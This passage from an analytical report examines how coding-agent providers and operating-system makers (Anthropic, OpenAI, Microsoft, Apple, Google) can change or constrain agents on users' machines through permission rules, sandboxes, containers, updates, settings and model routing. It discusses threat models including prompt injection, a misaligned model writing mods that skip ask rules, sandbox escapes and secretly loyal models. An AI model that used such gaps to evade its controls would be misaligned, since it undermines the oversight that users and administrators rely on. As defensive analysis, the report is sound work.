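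| Allow, ask and deny rules | The client | Works if a rule matches | None |
| Auto mode | Usually the provider's server, then the client | Works if the verdict is honest and correct | None |
| The agent's own sandbox | The operating system, within limits the client sets | Strong for the commands it covers | None, since the client can start commands without it |
| A container or virtual machine that the user controls | The operating system or a separate machine | Strong for everything outside it | Strong for everything outside it |

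A coding agent's own sandbox does not bind its provider, even though the operating system enforces it. On a Mac, for example, Codex starts each command with a description of what that command may access. The system enforces whatever description it receives, and the next version of Codex could supply a broader one or none at all. An administrator's list of permitted profiles has the same weakness, because it works only as long as new versions of Codex apply it.

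Providers regularly change their permission systems through updates. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI removed an option that let Codex work in the project folder without asking, though many people's scripts relied on it. OpenAI also retired a strict policy under which Codex asked before running anything except commands it knew to be safe. Another change made the sandbox on Linux and Windows block forbidden paths in cases where it had previously let commands through.

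Anthropic gave users less say in these decisions in the autumn of 2026. On October 31, Claude Code stopped asking people on Team and Enterprise plans to approve settings fetched from Anthropic's servers, even settings that run a command or weaken the sandbox. On November 9, it stopped showing permission prompts for actions that come from *mods*, a type of extension, even if the user had written an ask rule for those actions. Deny rules and an organisation's policies still apply to actions from mods.

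On the same day, Claude Code began to turn on model-written mods without asking the user, in auto and bypass modes. A model in auto mode can therefore write a mod whose actions don't trigger the user's ask rules, although the classifier reviews the file before the model saves it. Anthropic listed all of this in its public changelog, but a user who wrote an ask rule in October and left it unchanged had less protection in November.

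Any self-updating program can ignore its own settings, as a defender of the ordinary-update view would point out. That is true of the client, and outsiders have a reasonable chance of catching such a change. Codex's code is public, including its reviewer's default policy, and anyone can compare two versions of an installed program. The argument is weaker for auto mode, where a dishonest verdict would leave no changed file to compare.

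Client rules are still worth having. Someone who hides instructions in a web page can influence the model but normally can't replace the client, so deny rules and the agent's sandbox remain in force. They also remain in force against a misaligned model, as long as it can't get permission to edit the client's settings. Someone worried mainly about hijacking can reasonably put most of their effort into these rules.

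Protection from the provider has to come from something the provider's software can't change, such as a separate user account, container, virtual machine or company firewall that the agent has no administrator rights over. If the provider's client searched for login keys inside a virtual machine that held one project and no keys, it would find none.

Users can easily weaken such a boundary by accident. Anthropic warns that giving sandboxed commands access to the control channel of Docker, a container system, effectively gives them access to the whole computer. People also tend to copy keys into a container so the agent can publish code, but OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex login.

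Even a well-built container leaves the provider some power. The agent has to reach the provider's servers to work, so the provider can receive anything inside the container. The code the agent writes also leaves the container when the programmer accepts it, along with any flaw the model has put in it. Anthropic recommends an outer boundary like this as extra protection for unattended work in auto mode, and requires one for runs that skip permission checks. The boundary is meant to guard against the agent's actions, but it also limits what Anthropic could do.

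The boundary also has to come from someone other than the provider. A container built into the operating system can restrict another company's agent, but the operating system's maker can rewrite the container in the next update. This is a particular concern for execution containers in Windows, because Microsoft supplies both the operating system and an assistant that runs on it.

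## Who controls an assistant built into the operating system?

When an operating system's maker also builds the assistant, one company writes both the assistant and the limits on it. Those limits can still protect users against prompt injection or a misaligned model.

Microsoft has published a detailed design for agents on Windows. Apple and Google have taken different approaches, and Apple has agreed to base its next models on Google's.

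### A separate account for the agent

In October 2025 Microsoft announced Copilot Actions for Windows 11, an experimental agent that looks at the screen and clicks, types and scrolls. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) lists sorting holiday photos, converting files and extracting information from a PDF among its uses. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) warns that a prompt injection could lead such an agent to leak data or install malware. Microsoft responded by treating the agent as a separate user of the computer.

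The agent features are off by default. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn them on, and doing so enables them for everyone who uses the PC. Windows then gives each agent its own account, without administrator rights, and the user shares files with it much as they would with another person's account on the same PC. Windows can also distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. In early versions, people who tried to shut down while Copilot was working could see a warning that someone else was still using the PC.

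The agent works in an *agent workspace*, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in their own session. The agent can see little of what the user is doing. Microsoft chose a session because a full virtual machine would use more resources, and it has promised to treat escapes from the workspace as security flaws.

An agent in the workspace can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the features on gave agents read and write access to all six. Later preview builds ask first, and the user can choose "always", "ask every time" or "never" for each agent. The agent can also open any folder that every account on the PC can open, and any app installed for all users.

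For most people, those six folders hold nearly everything they would mind losing. The limit is more useful for protecting secrets that programs store elsewhere in the user's profile, such as saved browser passwords and a programmer's login keys.

Microsoft's stated goals include having users approve every request for their data and every action, but its approval rules for Copilot Actions are looser. It says the agent "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps, and that a user who picks "always" won't see further requests for the six folders.

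Agents that integrate with Windows must also carry a signature from a trusted source. Windows can block a malicious or badly behaved agent if its signature is revoked. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes similar rules for agent connectors, the tool servers through which agents reach apps and system functions. By default, Windows lists a connector only if it has a signature, declares what it needs and can run in a contained environment. Developers can relax these checks on their own machines for testing.

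Revocation works well against a bad program, but it is crude against a bad model on a remote server because the signature doesn't cover the model. Windows could block the whole agent, but only after somebody noticed the problem.

These protections cover agents that use the workspace, but a coding agent installed as an ordinary program normally runs in the user's own session, with the user's rights. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a second set of controls for such agents. These controls can label the agents' processes, filter their access to files and networks, and run their tool calls in containers.

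### Who writes the container's policy

Those containers are Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which Microsoft announced on June 2, 2026. A policy lists the files and network addresses a program may use, and the operating system enforces it. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement of the general release that October, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the production server's configuration. If it tries to edit the configuration as a shortcut, the container should block the edit.

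Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) sets out several strengths of container:

- Process isolation puts a boundary around a single process, such as a script the model has just written. It is fast enough for everyday coding, and the command-line version of GitHub Copilot was an early adopter.
- Session isolation gives the agent a different user account and keeps it away from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. This stops it from typing into the user's windows or showing a fake one. The first release supported only sessions without an interactive desktop.
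- Micro-virtual machines, which were still on the roadmap in June, use the processor's hardware to separate the agent from the rest of the computer. Microsoft wants them for riskier work, and cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

The preview version of MXC offered weak protection. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of notes on dsebastien's website from before the general release, quotes Microsoft's warning that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. The default policies were "overly permissive", and on Windows a policy couldn't yet name paths to block. Microsoft dropped the preview label on October 7, which suggests that it now has confidence in the containers, but customers can't tell from that alone which of those gaps it has closed.

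Microsoft writes in the October announcement that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." Whether MXC meets that standard depends on who writes the policy. Software inside a container can't widen its own access, but the agent's developer may run only the model's commands inside and leave the client outside. In that case the client sets the policy, so MXC restricts the provider no more than Codex's own sandbox does.

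An employer can write the policy itself rather than leave it to the agent's developer. Administrators can use Intune, Microsoft's system for managing a company's devices, to require a container and set its file and network rules. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) explains that this gives them more control over how Windows responds when an agent requests a container. If a new version of Codex then requested more access, Windows could refuse it. People with a home PC don't normally have Intune, so they depend mostly on what the agent's developer chose.

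Support also varies by agent. In October, Millward said that MXC worked with agents including Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw, and that support for others, including Claude Code, was still to come.

### What had shipped by December 2026

Microsoft's Agent 365 manages agents across a company. It keeps an inventory of them and applies rules through Intune, Entra (identity) and Defender (security). Many of the parts were new or unfinished in late 2026.

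| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts, agent workspace and Copilot Actions on local files | In preview from November 2025, with no general release announced by October 2026 |
| Execution containers | Generally available since October 7, 2026 |
| Micro-virtual machines | Planned |
| Agent 365 | Generally available |
| Intune rules for containers | Rolling out in November 2026 for supported agents |
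| Cutting off company data from PCs with unapproved agents | Public preview |
| Defender's monitoring and blocking of local agents | Generally available to customers on one of its business plans |
| Separate Entra identities for local agents | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |

Microsoft (2026) announced that Intune administrators could mark a PC as noncompliant if it ran an agent they had banned. The PC would then lose access to company data until the user removed the agent. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026), who writes for Intune administrators, likes this approach because companies already use it for outdated or unencrypted machines. But he points out that Microsoft hadn't explained how it finds agents or what counts as one. This matters because administrators can't enforce a ban on a program that nobody has recognised as an agent.

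The Defender controls are further along. According to Burgerhout, they can record or block the activity of Claude Code, Claude Desktop and several versions of GitHub Copilot, and they cover ChatGPT and OpenClaw through the network. So Microsoft already has a working way for businesses to stop both Microsoft's agents and those of other companies.

Microsoft was also still changing Copilot on the PC. *Microsoft Introduces Unified Copilot Desktop App With Code and Autopilot Features* (Giret, 2026) reports that the company launched a desktop app in September 2026 that combines chat, coding and agents. Millward adds that Microsoft planned for Copilot to organise files, troubleshoot the PC and carry out workflows with the user's permission, and expected to start rolling this out "in the coming months". Copilot will use models on the PC for some tasks and models in the cloud for others.

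### Siri, Gemini and Chrome

Siri acts mainly through App Intents, a system in which app developers declare the actions their apps offer, such as sending a message or starting a workout. Siri picks an action and fills in the details, and the app's code carries it out. A developer can require the user to confirm an action or unlock the phone first. An assistant limited in this way can do harm by choosing the wrong action or recipient, but it can't perform an action that no app offers.

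Apple runs smaller models on the device and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, its own servers. It designed its devices to send requests only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log. Since December 2024, Siri has also been able to pass questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and by default it asks the user first.

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models, including those behind a more personal Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini. The companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

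Google has given its own assistant more freedom. In February 2026 it announced that Gemini would be able to carry out multi-step tasks inside some Android apps, such as ordering food or a taxi, starting with a few recent phones. The user starts the task and can watch or stop it. A month earlier, Google had launched a feature for paying subscribers in the United States that lets Gemini operate websites in Chrome. Android and Chrome include a small on-device model, Gemini Nano, but the larger models that plan tasks like these run on Google's servers.

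Google said in December 2025 that Chrome's agent must ask the user before actions such as opening banking or medical sites, signing in with a saved password, making a purchase or sending a message. A second model checks whether each proposed action fits the user's request. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. Google makes both models, so this check has the same weakness as the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex.

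### How much authority each company gains

| Company | What it could already change | What an assistant or agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | All of Windows | A model that chooses actions on the PC |
| Apple | All of iOS and macOS | A model that chooses among actions that apps offer |
| Google | Chrome and much of Android | A model that operates websites and some apps |
| OpenAI or Anthropic, with its own agent | Little or nothing on most of these machines | Commands with the user's rights, and an update channel for the client |
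| A company that supplies the model for a system maker's assistant | Little or nothing | Influence over the assistant's choices, within limits the system maker sets |

Microsoft could have searched a customer's PC for confidential bids before Copilot existed, by sending out a Windows update that searched every file and uploaded the likely ones. Its access also goes deeper than any coding agent's. Microsoft's November 2025 account of Windows security describes a recovery system through which it can send repairs to PCs that no longer start. OpenAI or Anthropic can access files on a customer's PC only after the customer installs its software. Installing Codex or Claude Code lets the provider reach whatever the user can reach, subject to the limits in the previous section.

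So the outside provider gains far more. This supports part of the new-power view, since companies that had no code on these machines a few years ago now have a way to run it there. It also supports the ordinary-update view's point that AI providers are joining a group of companies that have even more power.

An assistant would help the system maker read users' files mainly by making the activity look less suspicious. Security staff would be alarmed if part of Windows suddenly started reading every document, but much less so if Copilot did, because users ask Copilot to read documents every day. A model can also read a contract and judge whether it matters, which a keyword search can't do, but Microsoft didn't need an assistant for that because an update could have sent the files to a model on its servers.

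An assistant can also change who within a company has power over customers' computers, even when the company's total power barely changes. Before Copilot, a Microsoft employee who wanted to misuse Windows updates needed access to the systems that build and sign Windows. Now the people who train Copilot's models, write its instructions or decide which model answers a request can also affect what happens on customers' PCs. They don't have the update team's system-wide rights, but their changes may go through a different review.

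A misaligned model gains more than anyone in that team, because it had no way onto an ordinary PC until somebody made it part of an assistant. Agent accounts and containers are well suited to this danger, because the model doesn't control Windows and can't ship a version with weaker limits.

### When another company supplies the model

Microsoft doesn't want Copilot to depend on a single model. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October that AI products need a "harness layer that is able to take multiple models", along with memory and the ability to act. The company that writes this layer decides what information the model receives and which of its outputs can trigger actions on the computer. How much power the model's supplier keeps depends mostly on where the model runs.

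| Where the model runs | What the supplier can change | What the system maker can change |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's servers | The model, at any time | The instructions, the permission rules and the choice of supplier |
| The system maker's servers | Only the versions it hands over | All of the above, and when to adopt a new version |
| The user's device | Only the versions it hands over | All of the above, with each new model delivered as a file |

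When GitHub Copilot uses Claude, it sends requests to a model on the supplier's servers. If Anthropic changed that model, Microsoft could tighten its permission rules or switch models, but it would have to notice the change first.

Apple's agreement with Google leaves Google with less control. If the Gemini-based models run only on devices and Private Cloud Compute, Google can't alter them after Apple has installed them. Apple can test each version and reject it, and may also be able to look for planted behaviour in a model's internal activity. But Google would still have trained the underlying model, so a disposition planted during that training could carry over into Apple's models, and Apple's own training might not remove it.

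Outsiders have the best chance of investigating a model that runs on the device. They can copy the model file, compare it with the one on another machine and run it as often as they like. The model also keeps working as before if the supplier's servers change.

That benefit shrinks when software decides, task by task, whether to use the local model. *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Jaloza, 2026) describes plans for GitHub Copilot to make this choice itself. Whoever controls the routing could move a sensitive task from the PC to a server without altering either model. Microsoft presents the feature as a way to save on cloud costs, and it may well be, but a user who chose a local model to avoid a remote provider would need a way to lock that choice.

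### Can system makers hold AI providers in check?

A defender of the ordinary-update view could argue that Microsoft, Apple and Google can limit what AI providers can do on a user's computer. They can put another company's agent in a container and restrict which folders it reads, or block it if it turns malicious. They also have engineers who can investigate a suspicious agent, which most customers lack. And they have a commercial reason to protect users, since people will blame Windows if an agent on Windows wipes their files.

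The tools for this exist, at least for businesses, whose administrators can confine the whole of an agent such as Codex, client included.

However, the company that makes the operating system often provides an assistant too. Google trains Gemini, writes Chrome and supplies much of the software on Android phones, so no outside company stands between Gemini and Chrome's users as Microsoft does between Codex and users of Windows PCs. Microsoft sells Copilot and GitHub Copilot, trains some of its own models and held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. It also competes with Anthropic for programmers, and its security software can block Claude Code on their computers.

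Such a company could be slow to act against its own assistant or a partner's, and quick to act against a rival's. No public evidence shows that Microsoft has used its agent controls in this way. Defender can block Microsoft's own Copilot products as well as Claude Code, and the administrator chooses what to block. On the new-power view, the power to revoke signatures is more worrying, because whoever controlled it could disable a competitor's agent on many PCs at once.

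Apple has fewer conflicts of this kind because it buys much of its AI from other companies and doesn't sell a rival to Claude Code or Codex. It is probably the best placed of the three to act as a check on AI providers. But it depends on Google for the models behind its assistant, which might make it reluctant to reject a new version shortly before a big release.

The case for relying on system makers as a check on agents is strongest when another company supplies the agent and the customer, or the customer's employer, sets the rules. It is weakest for a built-in assistant on a home PC, because the same company can change the assistant, the model's instructions and the system that confines them. Even there, the assistant's agent account helps protect against hijacking and a model that goes wrong.

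Even that defence assumes that models play no part in producing or installing updates. Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026) says the company now uses AI to find, fix and validate security flaws in Windows, while human engineers approve the fixes. Microsoft is also testing an Intune agent that plans repairs for a company's PCs and can patch applications and the operating system. A misaligned model in that role could reach machines where nobody had turned on an assistant, and an agent account on those machines wouldn't contain it. Microsoft stresses that administrators keep control of what gets deployed, a statement Burgerhout singles out as worth rereading.

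## Can users and administrators refuse, delay or inspect a change?

Users and administrators have the most control over client updates, which arrive as files that they can hold back and compare. They have some control over remote settings and extensions, and very little over a model on the provider's servers.

### Holding back the client

Claude Code has several settings that slow or stop its updates, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. For example, the setting Anthropic describes under the heading "Pin a minimum version" only stops the client from going back to an older release, so new releases still arrive.

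| Setting | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stable channel | Delivers releases about a week late and skips those with major regressions | Anthropic chooses the releases |
| `minimumVersion` | Keeps the client from moving below a version | New versions still arrive |
| `requiredMaximumVersion` | Stops updates at a limit, and stops a client above the limit from starting | The client ignores an invalid value |
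| `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` | Stops background updates | Users can still update by hand |
| `DISABLE_UPDATES` | Stops background and manual updates | Somebody else has to deliver security fixes |

Anthropic added the upper limit in June 2026, when it let companies require an approved range of versions. According to its guide to managed settings, Claude Code ignores an invalid version limit, although it treats many other invalid restrictions as if they had their strictest value. The exception probably exists so that a typing error can't lock a whole company out.

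All of these controls depend on the installed client to apply them, so they can block a harmful version but can't restrain one that is already installed. Linux users who install Claude Code with apt, dnf or apk have stronger protection because upgrades require administrator rights. The client normally lacks those rights, so it can't replace itself.

The stable channel protects people by letting others run new versions first. In the earlier example, a bad update reached 2.4 million of 10 million machines in eight hours. If half of the machines that took updates promptly had been a week behind, it would have reached about 1.2 million. The other 1.2 million would have escaped if someone had withdrawn the release within the week. This protection depends on somebody running the newest version and noticing the problem. Anthropic also decides what goes into the stable channel and when, so an insider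 with enough authority could put a harmful release into both channels on the same day.

Users of other agents can hold back updates too. OpenAI publishes the command-line version of Codex on npm, a public package registry, where people can install a specific version. In Visual Studio Code, users can turn off automatic updates for an extension such as GitHub Copilot and go back to an earlier version.

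### What a valid signature proves

Since version 2.1.89, each release of Claude Code has come with a signed manifest, a short file that lists a SHA-256 checksum for the program on every platform. A checksum is a number computed from a file's contents, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 checksum. A user can check an installed program in four steps:

1. Download Anthropic's public key and compare its fingerprint with the one in the documentation.
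2. Download the manifest for the installed version, along with its signature.
3. Use the program gpg to confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed the manifest.
4. Compute the checksum of the program on the disk and compare it with the one in the manifest.

If everything matches, the program is exactly the one that someone with Anthropic's signing key approved. An intruder who controlled the download server but lacked the key would fail at the third step. An intruder who could also edit the documentation might swap the fingerprint, so a careful company would keep the one it first recorded.

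The signature check doesn't prove anything about what the program does. Amazon itself released the version of Amazon Q that contained the instruction to wipe computers, so it would have passed this kind of check. A signature also doesn't prove that everyone received the same program. Anthropic could sign two manifests for the same version number and send the second to a single customer, who would find out only by comparing checksums with other people.

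An outsider has to study the program to learn what the client does. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the command-line version switched to a native binary in April 2026. Inspecting a native binary takes reverse engineering. OpenAI publishes Codex's source code, which makes inspection much easier, though a suspicious user would still want proof that the program they downloaded was built from it.

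### Seven releases in twelve days

Anthropic's changelog lists seven dated releases from October 30 to November 10, 2026. They contain close to 150 additions and changes, 40 of them on November 6, not counting the bug fixes and smaller improvements that the changelog keeps in collapsed sections. An administrator who spent 15 minutes on each item would need about 37 hours in eight working days just to read the descriptions.

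Releases remained frequent afterwards. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a new version for each of the five days from November 17 to 21.

Some of these items matter to security teams. On October 21 Claude Code began sending companies' monitoring systems an event whenever a permission rule, a safety check or the sandbox stopped an action, and on October 27 it stopped sending them. An alarm built on those events would have worked for six days at most. After a June upgrade, described in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193*, companies that already logged their employees' prompts also began to receive the model's answers, unless they set a variable to prevent it.

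A large company could assign someone to read all this, but an individual programmer won't read it. A model from another company could sort the list in minutes, but it would be relying on Anthropic's own account of the changes. Anthropic describes the releases of October 18 and one of the two on October 22 only as "Bug fixes and reliability improvements".

A more realistic plan is for the company to stay on one version, test a newer one on a few machines every few weeks, and then move everyone to it. The company may notice problems during the test, but the test won't reveal code that stays inactive until something triggers it.

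### Settings the employer writes and Anthropic delivers

Companies can write settings for Claude Code in Anthropic's web console and have Anthropic's servers deliver them, or they can use their own device-management system to put a file or policy on each machine.

The October 31 release of Claude Code removed the approval prompt for server-delivered settings on Team and Enterprise plans. It also made Claude Code reject a stored copy of those settings that fails verification. This helps protect against someone tampering with the copy on the machine, but it gives the employee no control over what the server sends.

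Anthropic's current documentation contradicts that release note. Its guides to server-managed settings and to managed settings in general still describe a dialog that asks the user to approve hooks, weaker sandbox settings and some environment variables. The general guide mentions a version of Claude Code from November 24, so it was edited after the change. Release notes from the second half of November also mention the dialog, and on December 3 Anthropic stopped showing it when an organisation only enables a plugin.

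Most likely, the dialog still appears for other ways of signing in, such as an API key or a company's own gateway, and the guides are out of date. The guides also contradict each other on whether a company can give different groups different settings. An administrator can check whether the dialog appears by trying a harmless hook on a test machine. Until then, it is safer to assume that employees will see nothing.

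The old prompt gave employees little power to refuse a new command, because Claude Code exited if they did. But it showed them that the command was about to run on their machines, and in a company with hundreds of programmers, one of them might have asked why.

Someone who controlled Anthropic's delivery servers could send Claude Code settings that no account owner at the company had written. Anthropic offers an audit log of settings changes, but Anthropic keeps it. Claude Code can also run a company's own script when a local settings file changes, but not when settings arrive from the server. A company could still collect the copy of the settings that Claude Code saves on each machine and compare it with what the account owners wrote.

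Delivering settings through the company's own system only partly avoids that dependence. If a machine has both local settings and settings from Anthropic's servers, Claude Code by default uses the server's and ignores most of the local ones, even if the server has sent only one policy setting. Some local restrictions still apply, including certain sandbox locks and bans on particular tool servers. A company can have Claude Code combine the two sources, but only by turning that option on in the server's settings, which rank higher. Whoever controls the delivery servers could therefore override most of a company's local policy, including its ordinary deny rules. Nobody has reported Anthropic doing this.

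Claude Code doesn't fetch settings from Anthropic's servers when customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. These customers can therefore avoid the problem, though they still have to trust the cloud company.

The same settings are also fairly weak as a control on employees. Anthropic calls them "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and a user on an unmanaged computer can bypass them without administrator rights. A session can also start before the settings have arrived. Companies can prevent this by blocking Claude Code from starting until it has fetched them, but then employees can't start it during an outage at Anthropic.

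### Turning off feature flags

Since November 6, users have been able to set a variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, that stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags. Every flag then keeps the value built into the client, so a changed value can reach these users only in a new version, which they can delay like any other.

Previously, users who wanted to stop the flags had to turn off telemetry as well. That still works, according to the guide to managed settings, but companies that do it lose the data behind their own usage dashboards, so the new variable is an improvement for them. Release notes from late November still mention sessions without flags, which suggests that Anthropic hasn't withdrawn the option.

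Auto mode's server-side check may not work for users who refuse flags, and they seem to get a less reliable program. In November, Anthropic fixed several bugs that affected sessions without flags. In one of them, which affected cloud sessions and companies' own remote machines, a command the user had approved could still run after they pressed Stop if the approval arrived after a restart. Anthropic had probably already turned on the fixes by flag for everyone else.

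A user who closes one channel also has to watch for new ones. On October 26, Claude Code began loading model settings from a signed file on Anthropic's download server for customers who use it through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry. Those customers don't normally receive feature flags. Customers who know about this can turn it off with a different variable.

### Plugins and tool servers

The person who writes an agent's configuration can pin a tool server that runs on the user's machine to one version by adding an exact version number to the package name. In Kapner and colleagues' sample, a quarter of the setups with tool servers lacked an exact version number for at least one package. Pinning doesn't work for a tool server on somebody else's computer, because the publisher can change the code at any time and the user can only keep the connection or cut it.

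Plugins can have version constraints too. Since April, Claude Code's automatic updates have been able to pick the newest tagged release that satisfies the constraint, according to the Japanese-language *Claude Code Changelog* (2026). A constraint that allows any minor release still lets in a malicious one, and a publisher can move a tag to different code. Specifying an exact revision by its identifier in git, the system that stores the code, is safer because git computes the identifier from the revision's contents.

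Administrators can restrict which plugin marketplaces and tool servers employees use. Since November 9, Claude Code has refused to add a different source under the name of a marketplace the company has declared. This would help against impostors like the fake Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace.

Anthropic also announced that marketplaces a company had declared in its managed settings would start to update automatically on or after November 30, unless an administrator opted out for each one. The release note was dated November 24, so companies that had relied on the old default to keep their plugins from changing had about six days' notice. An update can also install other plugins that the updated plugin depends on, although Claude Code now names them in its notice.

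Since December 1, Claude Code's tool for checking plugins has listed the commands and servers named in a plugin's own files. A reviewer can see from the list that a plugin starts a particular program, but still has to read the program to find out what it does.

Cursor gives a team's administrators similar powers over tool servers and network addresses. Its release notes describe a bug that stopped users' personal tool approvals from working if their team had set no controls.

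### Fixing a model version

Someone who doesn't want a new model can select an old one by its full name, such as claude-fable-5-1, instead of a short name that Anthropic can point to a different model. A short name can also refer to different models on different platforms. In late November Anthropic pointed "sonnet" to Sonnet 5.5 on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry but left it at Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock. That change came with a client release, so customers who delayed the client update kept the old model under that name. On Foundry, customers also have to deploy a model in their own account before anyone can use it, so they can refuse a new model by not deploying it.

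Administrators can set a model for the whole company, but Anthropic calls this setting "a default, not a lock" because employees can pick another model for a session. To prevent employees from using a new model until the company has tested it, an administrator has to list the permitted models in a separate setting.

Specifying a full model name doesn't guarantee that Claude Code will always use that model. When Anthropic's safety systems flag a message, Claude Code may retry the request on another model. Users can choose to be asked each time, or set a variable to turn off this switching. Anthropic can also change users' saved choices, as it did when it migrated users of Fable 5.1 in November.

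Users can refuse a change only if the old model also stays available. In June, OpenAI removed two models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, which shows that a customer's plan can matter as much as the model's age. Anthropic gave users a month's notice, from October 30 to November 30, before removing a faster mode for Opus 4.8. It said that requests for that mode would then fail instead of falling back to the standard speed. Errors are inconvenient, but customers can see from them that something has changed.

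Claude Code has become better at showing which model answered. In June, it began warning users when the model they had requested was out of date or had been automatically replaced by a newer one (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*). In November, it added a line that stays on screen while the session is using a different model because a message was flagged, and it began including the answering model's name in the records that companies can collect. As in Codex's logs, the provider supplies the names, so checking them wouldn't reveal whether the provider was lying.

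The user's own records are more useful for an investigation. Since October 14, Claude Code's local transcripts have included the system prompt, tools and parameters of each request, so an investigator can reproduce the request exactly. An equivalent record in Codex would be incomplete because OpenAI's server supplies the system message.

An investigator could resend old requests and look for differences. Because replies vary, this takes many attempts. Suppose the old model gave a certain answer half the time and the new one gives it 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

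*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

replies from each version. A company could afford that for a few dozen test prompts. It would catch a broad change in behaviour, perhaps within hours, but probably not one that needs a trigger. It also couldn't tell a retrained model from a change in the serving software.

### What refusing costs

A user who stays on an old client keeps its flaws. On November 21, Claude Code began asking for approval before running more of the commands that delete a home folder, a top-level folder or the working folder. Anyone who had frozen their version a week earlier did not get that protection. Another November release fixed a bug that could delete files, such as stored passwords, from a running session's project folder when someone stopped the remote-control server.

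Once a company has described a security flaw and released a fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. A week's delay is a reasonable default for ordinary releases, but administrators need a quick way to let urgent fixes through.

Model changes limit how long a user can refuse client updates. Anthropic warns that a newly launched model may need a newer client than the stable channel provides, and providers retire old models. A company that freezes its client will eventually lose the models that client supports and be unable to use their replacements.

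Delaying a change works well for letting other people find problems first, but badly for refusing it permanently. Someone who distrusts the provider itself gains little from receiving the same change a week later, unless they or somebody they trust examines it in that week.

### Public logs, attestation and local models

**A public log of releases** would make it much harder to send one customer a special version. The provider would record every release's checksum in a log that anyone can read and nobody can change undetected. Clients would install only releases whose checksums are in the log.

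Such logs usually arrange the checksums in a *Merkle tree*. The operator pairs up the checksums, computes a new one from each pair, and repeats this until one checksum, the root, remains. Altering any old entry would change the root. To show that a release is in a log of *n* entries, the operator supplies about log₂ *n* checksums (20 for a million entries), from which anyone can recompute the root. Independent monitors compare the roots that different people receive, so the operator can't show one customer a different log without risking discovery.

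A public log of releases looks like the easiest remedy to adopt, since Anthropic already publishes a signed manifest for each release. It would also work for feature flags and server-delivered settings, if the provider logged a checksum of each set and kept companies' private settings out of public view. But a log doesn't show what a program does, so a provider could still publish a harmful release openly without anyone recognizing the harm.

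**Attestation** would let users check whether the model has changed. A security chip in the server signs a statement listing the software the server has loaded, and the client checks the statement before it sends a prompt. Apple already does this for the software on Private Cloud Compute. An AI provider could add to the statement a checksum of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and enter the checksum in a public log without publishing the weights.

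A customer could then confirm that today's model is the same as yesterday's and everyone else's. That would make a model change more like a client update. Customers could delay a new version, at least while the provider kept the old one running, and the provider couldn't retrain a model under an old name without customers being able to tell.

A useful attestation would also have to cover the system message and the routing rules, because the provider could change those instead of the weights. Large models run across many chips, and providers often adjust the software that serves them, so the log would contain many harmless changes. The check also has to run in a program that the provider doesn't control, because a harmful client could skip it. A secretly loyal model would still pass every time, because a checksum identifies the weights without revealing whom the model serves.

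**Running an open-weight model locally** lets the user refuse, delay or inspect a change today, because the model is a file that stays the same until the user replaces it. The user needs suitable hardware and is limited to what the available models can do. The file might also contain a planted disposition from the start, though its maker could not change the user's copy afterwards.

A company could use a local model for its most sensitive projects and a provider's newest model for the rest, which would limit what a bad model change could affect.

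The table shows the controls that Claude Code customers connecting directly to Anthropic had in December 2026, with a local model for comparison.

| Route | Refuse | Delay | Inspect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client update | Yes, by blocking updates | Yes, with the stable channel or an upper version limit | The file and signature easily, the behaviour only with expert work | Yes, by installing an older version |
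| Server-managed settings | Account owners can; employees mostly can't on managed machines | Account owners choose when to save a change | Yes, from the copy on each machine | Account owners can, usually within an hour |
| Feature flags | Yes, but only all at once and with some loss of features | Only by using the client's built-in values | Partly, because the effect of a value depends on the client's code | Only by going back to the built-in values |
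| Plugins and local tool servers | Yes | Yes, by fixing an exact version | Yes, for code on the disk | Yes, while a copy of the old version exists |
| Remote tool servers | Yes, by blocking the server | No | No | Only the publisher can |
| Model on Anthropic's servers | Only by using a different model | Only between named versions, while Anthropic offers the old one | Only the name that the server reports and the replies | Only while Anthropic offers the old one |
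| Local open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes, though a hidden disposition may escape notice | Yes, by keeping the old file |

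## What the law and internal review require before a change ships

Customers can't examine a model on a provider's servers, so they depend on others, mostly the provider's own staff, to check a change before it reaches them. In the European Union and the three US states with laws on the most advanced AI models, no regulator has to approve a new version of a coding agent, or a new model behind it, before release.

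The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers the security of software and connected devices. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of the most capable models.

| Law | Client update | Model change | Before release | After something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
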